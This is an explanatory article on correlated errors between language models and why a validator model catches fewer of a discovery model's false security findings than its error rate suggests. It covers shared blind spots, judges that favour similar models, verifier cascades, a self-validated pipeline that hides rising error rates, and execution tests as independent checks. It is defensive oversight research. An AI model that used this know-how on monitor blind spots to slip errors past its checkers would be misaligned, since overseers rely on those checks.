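Engineers asked this question about human programmers long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

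*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

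Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. Coming from the same university didn't explain the shared failures, because the same faults appeared in versions from both universities.

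Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many people make. If that also holds for language models, a validator will be less useful, because a candidate that reaches it has usually passed the discovery model's own tests, and any mistakes left are more likely to be ones the validator makes too.

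The experiment covered one small program, and some proponents of N-version programming attacked it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that several versions may be less reliable together than independence predicts, not that they are useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that they can still make a system usefully more reliable.

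### Agreement on wrong answers

Studies of language models measure shared mistakes in two ways. Some count how often two models fail on the same question, as Knight and Leveson did with programs. Others take only the questions both models got wrong and count how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the second measure on two large public collections of multiple-choice results.

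| Collection | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much various features of the models contributed to agreement. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added only 5.

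A model's name doesn't always show its origin. Google's text-unicorn and a Palmyra model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who used one to check the other would have gained hardly any independence by using two suppliers.

The random baseline in the table is probably too low. It gives every wrong option the same chance of being chosen, but test writers often include one that looks right. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarities between particular models. This matters little for a pipeline, because a false claim that every model accepts will get past the validator just as easily as one that only the finder and the validator accept.

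### CAPA, and judges that favour similar models

Overall agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

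The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If the two models agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean that the models make more similar mistakes.

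When a model's probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of its top choice. Two models that put 51% and 49% on the same option then count as nearly identical, even if they choose different options.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine models marked free-text answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. Some of those models deserved higher scores because they were more accurate. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 before the researchers controlled for accuracy. Afterward it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and still statistically significant for every judge.

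For example, one large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, where the answers were known, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

The bias also extended to similar models from other families, so a validator may judge a discovery model too favorably even when different companies made the two models. This result is a correlation, though. Proving that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

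### Nine judges with about two votes

Another way to measure shared mistakes is to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

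Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. It is 0 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. With k judges and an average correlation r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

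The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong label.

Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity isn't the main explanation for these errors. Some may still be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the panel's value across all 1,000 items, from 2.2 votes to 1.9.

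### How much a change of model helps

Kohli's panel included two pairs of models from the same family, so the models' errors can be compared within and across families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) made the same comparison with 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
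|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mixed questions, mostly easy for current models (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

By Kohli's formula, two judges from different families are worth about 1.44 votes, only slightly more than the 1.39 or so for two from the same family. The most strongly correlated pair on the panel, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a larger difference on true-or-false claims, with correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

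Asking the same model again gives a much less independent answer than asking a related model. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found correlations of 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models when 15 open models estimated quantities. So using a different model appears to provide most of the gain in independence, and choosing one from another company adds much less.

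Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear benefit from using a validator from a different model family. This may be because their validators read the solver's full solution, while the models in these newer tests answered each question without seeing another model's work. If so, using a different family should matter most when the validator reads the discovery model's argument.

A developer could also measure how different two models are instead of judging by who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts that share many patterns compress into a smaller file together, so the file size indicates how similarly two models write. Models that wrote less alike also chose the same wrong answer less often, after adjusting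 for accuracy and similarity in meaning. This held on all ten tests, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models selected for writing differently gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar accuracy. The method needs no questions with known answers, so it is easy to try on a list of possible validators.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

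Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, which is about two and a half times the roughly 2.1% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The ratio is uncertain with so few problems, and a handful of errors in the answer key would change it noticeably.

This excess grows with the number of models and disappears when there are only two. The correlation between a discovery model and a single validator therefore shows how often those two fail together. But a company that adds more checkers should expect them to help less than the pairwise correlations suggest.

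In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

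Manrique and colleagues don't give a baseline for that 87%, and it isn't necessarily comparable with the 33% in Kim and colleagues' work. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then two models choosing at random would score 67% on average, and a model that failed alone would score 100%. The majority vote's poor result is more useful evidence, although a vote that includes many weaker models can do worse than the best model alone even if the models' errors are only weakly related.

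Manrique and colleagues also report that models clustered by ability rather than by company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the study grouped models by overall agreement, which rises whenever two models are both accurate. CAPA would have been a better test of whether the models made similar mistakes.

### Possible causes

Researchers have measured the correlations much more thoroughly than they have explained them. The most common explanation is shared training material. Kim and colleagues' results partly support this, since models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But these researchers have not shown that overlapping data causes the correlation between unrelated companies' models. Showing that would require training models on data with different amounts of overlap and comparing their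 mistakes.

Training a model on another model's output, as DeepSeek did to make its versions of Qwen, could also pass on mistakes. This might explain some surprising resemblances between companies' models, but it too is a conjecture, because none of these studies traced a shared error to such training.

The evidence that more capable models share more mistakes is firmer. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in both collections of test results, and again in an experiment on rating job applicants. Goel and colleagues found it among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. The reason is less clear. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, which weakens the explanation that strong models fail only on questions that are difficult for all of them. They also found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow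 instructions, and that models with a different underlying architecture may not be different enough to help.

Faulty answer keys could account for some of the shared mistakes. If 2% of a test's answers are wrong, they make up 5% of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 60%, but up to 40% for one that scores 95%. The best models would then seem to share many errors when they were sharing correct answers. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But these were only seven of more than 12,000 questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answers as possible errors and found that removing them barely changed the models' common mistakes.

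Every model gets some other questions wrong because the information needed to answer them is missing. Several of the hardest Colombian questions asked about a specific document that the models had not received, and at least one depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained, so a better model would have failed too. The missing callers in SonicWall's constructed example had the same effect. Missing information is the one cause that a pipeline's developer can remove directly, without changing the model.

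### From test questions to reported flaws

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often two models make the same mistake, because models that both answer wrongly have only a few wrong options to choose from. A discovery model searching a repository can be wrong in far more ways. Models that search freely often differ even in the real flaws they find.

A validator, though, checks a claim that the discovery model has already written, so its only possible mistake on a false claim is to accept it. It can do this even if it couldn't have come up with the claimed flaw itself. Error correlations such as Kohli's are therefore more relevant to a pipeline than the share of identical wrong options.

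Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures that models have in common. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question still has a 25% chance of guessing it, so at least one model in a large group usually gets it right. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without the answer options. At least one model answered each question correctly when the options were shown, but every model missed the same 10 questions (12.7%) when they weren't. Language models graded the free-text answers, so a few of those 10 may be grading mistakes, although the graders agreed well with one another.

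Different models also make the same mistakes on open-ended tasks with more objective marking. In another of Chen's tests, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems, which Chen graded by running the programs. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for numerical estimates and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on each question, even after removing the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. When copies of a model discussed their estimates over three rounds, the differences between the estimates shrank by 93%, but their shared error barely changed.

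Failing on the same task doesn't always mean making the same mistake, and programs that share a mistake can still fail on different tests. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the cosine fault made each of four programs fail dozens or hundreds of times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. Similarly, a discovery model and a validator might misunderstand a programming language in the same way and still judge most functions differently, because the misunderstanding affects the result for only some functions.

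None of these experiments measured how strongly a discovery model's errors correlate with a validator's on real security findings, and Kohli names code review as a task where the correlation may differ. Tools could lower it by giving the validator evidence that the discovery model lacked. The discovery model's own filtering could raise it, because the validator rarely sees the false claims that are easy to spot.

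## How shared mistakes get past the validator

Each model's error rate on false claims and the correlation between their errors determine how many false claims both models accept. Even a modest correlation can make a validator accept far more false claims in a pipeline than you would expect from its error rate alone.

### From correlation to false agreement

Take a large set of false claims. Let p1 be the share that the discovery model would accept as true, and p2 the share that the validator would accept. False agreement is the share that both accept. If their errors were independent, this would be p1 × p2. The correlation r measures how far the real overlap departs from that product:

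r = (false agreement − p1 × p2) ÷ √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Rearranging this gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

false agreement = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

In a pipeline, the validator sees only the false claims that the discovery model has already accepted and reported. Dividing by p1 gives the share of those that the validator accepts:

false agreement ÷ p1 = p2 + r × √(p2(1 − p2) × (1 − p1) ÷ p1)

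Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. The square root is then 0.9, so the validator accepts 10% of the discovery model's false findings if r is 0, 33% if r is 0.26 and 42% if r is 0.36. The table shows what happens to 1,000 false claims.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.26 | r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept | 10 | 33 | 42 |
| Only the discovery model accepts | 90 | 67 | 58 |
| Only the validator accepts | 90 | 67 | 58 |
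| Neither accepts | 810 | 833 | 842 |

These figures are illustrative. The two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, in which models judged ready-made claims on subjects such as geography and film reviews. The correlation in a security pipeline could be higher or lower. A discovery model also doesn't work through a fixed list of false claims, so its p1 is hard to define, let alone measure.

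Two models can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone, however correlated their errors are. If the discovery model accepts 10% of false claims and the validator accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time when they are correlated. In the worst case, the validator would let through half of the discovery model's false findings.

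### Testing a validator on the wrong mistakes

The validator accepts 100 of the 1,000 false claims in every column of the table, so a test on randomly chosen false claims would give the same 10% error rate for each column. The discovery model would have rejected most of the claims in such a test. At a correlation of 0.36, the validator accepts only 58 of the 900 false claims that the discovery model rejects, or about 6%. It accepts 42 of the 100 that the discovery model also accepts, and those 100 are the only false claims that would reach it in the pipeline.

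A developer who underestimates the false acceptance rate will overestimate precision. If 15% of candidates are real and the validator accepts 80% of the real ones, a developer who relied on a false acceptance rate of 10% would expect a precision of about 59%. Precision would be 30% if the rate were 33%, and 25% if it were 42%.

Experiments confirm that how many mistakes a validator catches depends heavily on which model made them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A developer who tested this validator on the small model's errors would expect it to accept about a third of wrong solutions, but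 it accepted five out of six of the stronger model's.

Qwen3-32B is also from the same model family as the validator, which may have contributed. But nearly all the validators, including those from other families, had more trouble with stronger models' errors. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made surface-level mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A false security report from a capable discovery model would probably look more like the strong models' solutions.

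Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found the same pattern with a validator from a different company. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to check answers to school mathematics problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rates for the three largest models were too close to rank.

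Rajput and colleagues distinguish two reasons a validator may accept a wrong answer. The validator may share a weakness with the model that wrote the answer, or the mistake may be so subtle that most checkers would miss it. The correlation in the formula doesn't separate these causes, because it counts any overlap between the two models' errors. Changing the model family might remove a shared weakness, but a subtle mistake calls for a more capable validator or better evidence.

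A more capable validator caught more of the mistakes in these tests. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the answers when only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

### Pairing models across families

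Gorbett and colleagues directly tested whether switching to a different model family reduces false agreement. They used 15 open models from five families, each with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: short factual statements, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, pairs of texts in which one may follow from the other, and film reviews with a claim about the reviewer's opinion.

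The researchers read each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to tell true claims from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Activations might contain information about a claim that the model's answer doesn't express, so two models' mistakes might be less similar internally than in their answers.

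After the researchers adjusted the outputs to give "Yes" as often as the probes did, false agreement occurred on 9.1% of false claims with the probes, compared with 13.3% with the outputs. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part of false agreement that independent errors would produce, p1 × p2, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs'.

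The comparison between families used two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a dividing line between the two groups.

| Probe | Error correlation within a family | Across families | False agreement within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
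| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell slightly with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This was partly because two families contained only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. When the researchers removed them, false agreement was still 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with mass-mean probes, and 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic probes. Among pairs of similar size, neither probe showed a reliable difference.

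A fall from 9.8% to 8.9% looks especially small because the percentages are shares of all false claims, including the many that neither model would accept. In the worked example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 also reduces false agreement by only 0.9 percentage points, from 4.2% to 3.3%, but about a fifth fewer false findings get past the validator. In the experiment, the relative reduction was about a tenth with mass-mean probes and zero with logistic probes, so the benefit of using a different model family was small in both absolute and relative terms.

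False agreement varied far more between individual pairs than between family averages, ranging from about 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset. On average, the less accurate model in a pair disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

### When the more independent validator is worse

A validator from another model family may make mistakes that are less like the discovery model's, but it may also make more of them. Suppose again that the discovery model accepts 10% of false claims, and that a developer can choose between two validators.

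| Validator | Error rate on false claims | Correlation with the discovery model | Share of its false findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 29% |
| Different family | 15% | 0.26 | 43% |

The same-family validator lets fewer false findings through, despite its higher correlation. At a correlation of 0.26, the different-family validator would need an error rate below about 8% to do better. This example reuses the earlier correlations, but the correlation between two real models might well change with their accuracy.

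Gorbett and colleagues found this trade-off among the model pairs they tested. On the short factual statements, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair had 0.6%. On the yes-or-no questions, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of less correlated errors.

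### Why two studies of model families seem to disagree

Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from validators in other families. That seems to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' result, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

One difference between the studies is that Lu and colleagues' validators judged answers another model had written, including its reasoning, whereas Gorbett and colleagues' models judged claims that neither had written. Lu and colleagues' validators accepted more wrong solutions when these resembled their own. Gorbett and colleagues' models could not favour their own work or be persuaded by each other's arguments. Gorbett and colleagues say that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this. Jin and colleagues found that models were strongly biased towards accepting their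 own wrong answers, though they compared individual models rather than families.

The studies also differed in whether the validator reasoned before giving a verdict. Lu and colleagues had theirs do so, which gives a model with different training a chance to notice a bad step. Gorbett and colleagues took an immediate "Yes" or "No", or read the activations at that point, and switched off extended reasoning in the six models that offered it.

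Finally, the same improvement would look larger in verifier gain than in false agreement. Verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues used, is precision minus the share of answers that were right to begin with. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and the validator accepts 90% of the right ones. If the validator's false acceptance rate falls from 42% to 33%, as in the worked example, verifier gain rises from 18 to 23 points, while false agreement falls by less than one point.

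Lu and colleagues' setting is closer to a security pipeline, where the validator judges another model's claims and can reason about them at length. That is a reason to prefer a validator from a different model family than the finder when two candidates are about equally accurate, but not to accept a much less accurate one. Neither study shows how large the benefit would be for security findings.

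### Why repeated checks catch less each time

A developer might respond to shared mistakes by adding more checks and keeping only the candidates that pass all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the effect of correlated errors on those checks. In one example, half of the candidates are real. Each check accepts all the real candidates and 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks' errors is 0.3.

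| Checks passed | Precision if errors were independent | Precision with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | 98.2% |

Each check removes the wrong candidates that are easiest to catch, so those that remain are more likely to pass the next check. For example, the first check might accept 300 of 1,000 wrong candidates. If the checks' errors were independent, the second would accept 30% of those, leaving 90. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second accepts 51%, leaving 153, and in Han's model the third accepts 62% of those. After five checks, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the share of accepted candidates that are wrong by a factor of 20.

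If every check accepts the same wrong candidates, adding more checks can't raise precision above a fixed limit. Suppose 15 of 100 candidates are real and every check accepts the same 10% of the wrong ones. About 8.5 wrong candidates then always survive alongside the 15 real ones, so precision can't exceed about 64%. Han recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding similar checks.

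Han tested these calculations only on simulated data. Jin and colleagues observed something similar in real models, though in a loop where the same model revised its answer after each check. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. The models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

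Han's calculation uses the validator's false acceptance rate on the discovery model's mistakes, and Han warns against measuring that rate with artificial errors or a different model's errors. A developer could run the validator twice on each of the discovery model's candidates that people have confirmed to be wrong. Two runs are enough to estimate how strongly repeated checks are correlated, but estimating the size of a complete blind spot takes many more.

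### A minimum that needs no answer key

Confirming which candidates are wrong takes expert time, so Gorbett and colleagues looked for what developers could learn about shared errors from the models' verdicts alone. Their method pairs each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. Each model judges the two statements separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which.

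If two models both accept both statements in a pair, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore the minimum rate of false agreement between them. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true statement. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so someone without the answer key can't tell its mistake from a correct verdict.

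In a security pipeline, the paired claims might be "at least one caller passes this function unchecked input" and "every caller checks the input first". If the discovery model and the validator each accept both claims, they must share an error. But both models may misunderstand what the check does, which is the kind of mistake a second model is supposed to catch. They may then each accept the first claim and reject the second, and the floor will not include their mistake.

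In the experiment, the share of false agreement that the floor accounted for depended on how the researchers read the models' verdicts. With the models' ordinary outputs, it was 71% to 98% on the four datasets with suitable pairs. Those outputs were biased towards "Yes", which made contradictions common. After the researchers adjusted for this, the range was 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both statements in each pair, it was 5% to 77%. A validator trained to answer consistently would contradict itself less often, so its floor could be close to zero even if it shared many errors with the discovery model.

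The verdicts alone can't provide a useful maximum, because without labels an observer can't rule out that every claim both models accept is false. The method also fails if the paired claims aren't true opposites. "Only the network code calls this function" and "only the file code calls this function" could both be false, in which case two models that rejected both would be correct. If both claims in a pair were true, the method would count correct answers as errors when calculating the floor.

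Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which of the agreed claims were most likely to be false. They ranked the claims by how unsure the less confident probe was, which worked better than chance. If reviewers had time to check only a tenth of the agreed claims, 23% of the claims they checked would be false if they started from the top of one such ranking, compared with 10% if they chose at random. This method requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide. A ranking based on the models' output probabilities was less accurate, and on the questions that invite misconceptions it was barely better than chance.

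### Why agreement can't measure accuracy

Statisticians can estimate judges' error rates without an answer key. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the correct answer to each question, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each judge's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

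The method assumes that validators make independent errors once the true answer is fixed. Agreement is then strong evidence, because if three validators each accept 10% of false claims independently, all three will accept only 1 false claim in 1,000. But suppose the validators share a misunderstanding. Out of 1,000 false claims, all three accept the same 50, and each accepts another 50 that the other two reject. The method will probably treat the shared 50 as true and count every validator as correct on them. It will estimate each validator's error rate at about 5%, half the real figure, because it can only find mistakes on which the validators disagree.

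False agreement between two models can't exceed the lower of their error rates, so Gorbett and colleagues used the lower estimated rate as a ceiling. On the film reviews, when they read the models' outputs, measured false agreement exceeded the ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs, which means the estimated error rates were too low. On the short factual statements, it exceeded the ceiling for only 9 of 105 pairs. A developer without labels couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

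Assuming that errors are independent can also cause trouble when one model repeats a check. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* describes a method that asks a checker about each plan several times and estimates the checker's error rates from the number of acceptances. The method treats the repeated answers as independent, although the paper acknowledges that they may be correlated and that a checker may err more often on some plans than on others. A checker that misunderstands a plan will tend to accept it every time, and the method would then count each acceptance as further evidence that the plan is valid.

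Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that in some cases, a method that assumes the judges' errors are independent keeps getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges it has, even though each judge is right more often than not. This happens because most of the judges are sometimes wrong together, and the method takes their agreement as decisive. In the same cases, a method that correctly accounts for how the judges' errors are related makes almost no mistakes once there are enough judges.

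Balasubramanian and colleagues built such a method, which estimates how strongly the judges' verdicts influence or follow one another. It outperformed the standard methods on three real datasets with six language models as judges, but it still depends on assumptions about the form of the correlations. Gorbett and colleagues show why some assumption is unavoidable. If two models consistently accept one statement in a pair and reject its opposite, their verdicts look the same whether both models are right or both are wrong.

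When a pipeline calculates a quality figure from its own validator's verdicts, the figure misses any errors the validator misses. Rajput and colleagues showed this with a system in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini checked the answers. A stronger model's answers replaced the rejected ones, and the researchers retrained the Qwen model on the replacements after each round. According to the validator's verdicts, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout the run. The real figure ranged from 14% to 32%, because retraining had made the Qwen model worse and the validator did not detect this. The results come from a single training run and the exact course might differ in another, but the gap is too large to be an accident of one run.

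Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly checking a small sample against answers that don't depend on the validator. This can reveal shared mistakes, but correcting them may take much more checking. In their simulation of a system that learned from its validator's rejections, 25% of the delivered answers remained wrong. Adding true answers for a random 40% of the items to the training data reduced this only to 22%, because most of the extra checks went to items that the validator had already judged correctly.

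## Tests that do not rely on a model's judgement

In Agarwal's first campaign on the OpenSSL encryption library, more than 80 agents agreed on a flaw that did not exist, including all ten dedicated reviewers, one of them from a more capable tier. A separate instance with a fresh context then refuted the finding by compiling OpenSSL and running three test cases.

The supposed flaw was a padding oracle. An encrypted message can carry its own key, wrapped in filler bytes called padding that follow a fixed format. If a program responds differently to valid and invalid padding, an attacker can send it many altered copies of a message and gradually work out the key from the responses.

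The agents assumed that whenever the padding was valid, OpenSSL would recover the message's real key and respond differently. That is true of the original message, but when an altered copy has valid padding, OpenSSL recovers a wrong key and decryption fails an integrity check, just as it does when the padding is invalid. The attacker sees the same failure in both cases, so they can't tell whether the padding was valid.

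Every agent that started from the faulty assumption reached the same conclusion, so extra reviewers added no evidence. Most of Agarwal's agents were Claude models, so their agreement doesn't show how a model from another family would have judged the claim. The instance that ran the test may well have been a Claude model too, but it didn't have to notice the faulty assumption, because OpenSSL returns the same values whatever the model running it assumes.

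Agarwal partly blames a habit from reviewing technical standards, where agents can only reason from the text. The agents did the same with OpenSSL, although they could have run the code. After tests became mandatory, a second OpenSSL campaign found a real, moderate-severity vulnerability, but Agarwal had also given the discovery agents better background material.

### Evidence that ordinary code can check

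An execution test runs code to see whether the claimed behaviour occurs. Cloudflare requires one with every confirmed finding and treats a finding without a working test as fake. In a typical case, a hunting agent compiles a thirty-line loop that parses messages and runs it with memory protection switched on. The test shows that the loop reads from the stack, an area of memory for temporary data, instead of the message. Anyone can repeat the test because it runs on the original source code and stays with the finding.

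Cloudflare requires the test to fail before the patch and pass after it, which gives further evidence that the bug caused the failure. A test that fails because of a missing library, for instance, will still fail after the patch. However, the system normally reruns only the affected test, so a pass is little evidence that the patch hasn't broken something else.

Cloudflare's agents write their own tests. At XBOW, a company that builds agents to attack web applications, developers write the checking code in advance and an agent only supplies the evidence. Dolan-Gavitt justified this approach in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, by arguing that vulnerabilities are so rare that a model's opinion would have to be extremely accurate to be useful on its own.

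The table shows some of XBOW's checks.

| Claimed flaw | Evidence from the agent | What the checking code does |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can read private files or run commands on the server | A secret string that XBOW planted on the server | Compares the string with the original |
| An attacker can inject database commands | Two web requests that should make the database wait one second and five seconds | Sends both requests and measures the difference |
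| An attacker can run a script in another user's browser | A web address | Opens the address in an automated browser and looks for a pop-up message from the target site |
| An attacker can make a site store an error page and serve it to others | A normal request and a changed value for one field | Sends the normal request ten times, sends the changed one, then checks whether a normal request now returns the error |

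The agent can adapt its evidence to the target, for example by encoding a database command in the form that a particular site accepts. The code can measure a delay without any information about how the attack works.

Developers can make a check stricter, but it will then miss more real flaws. To confirm that an attacker can read any file on a server, they could ask the agent for a request that returns one well-known file, or for a script that returns whichever file they name. The script is harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write one.

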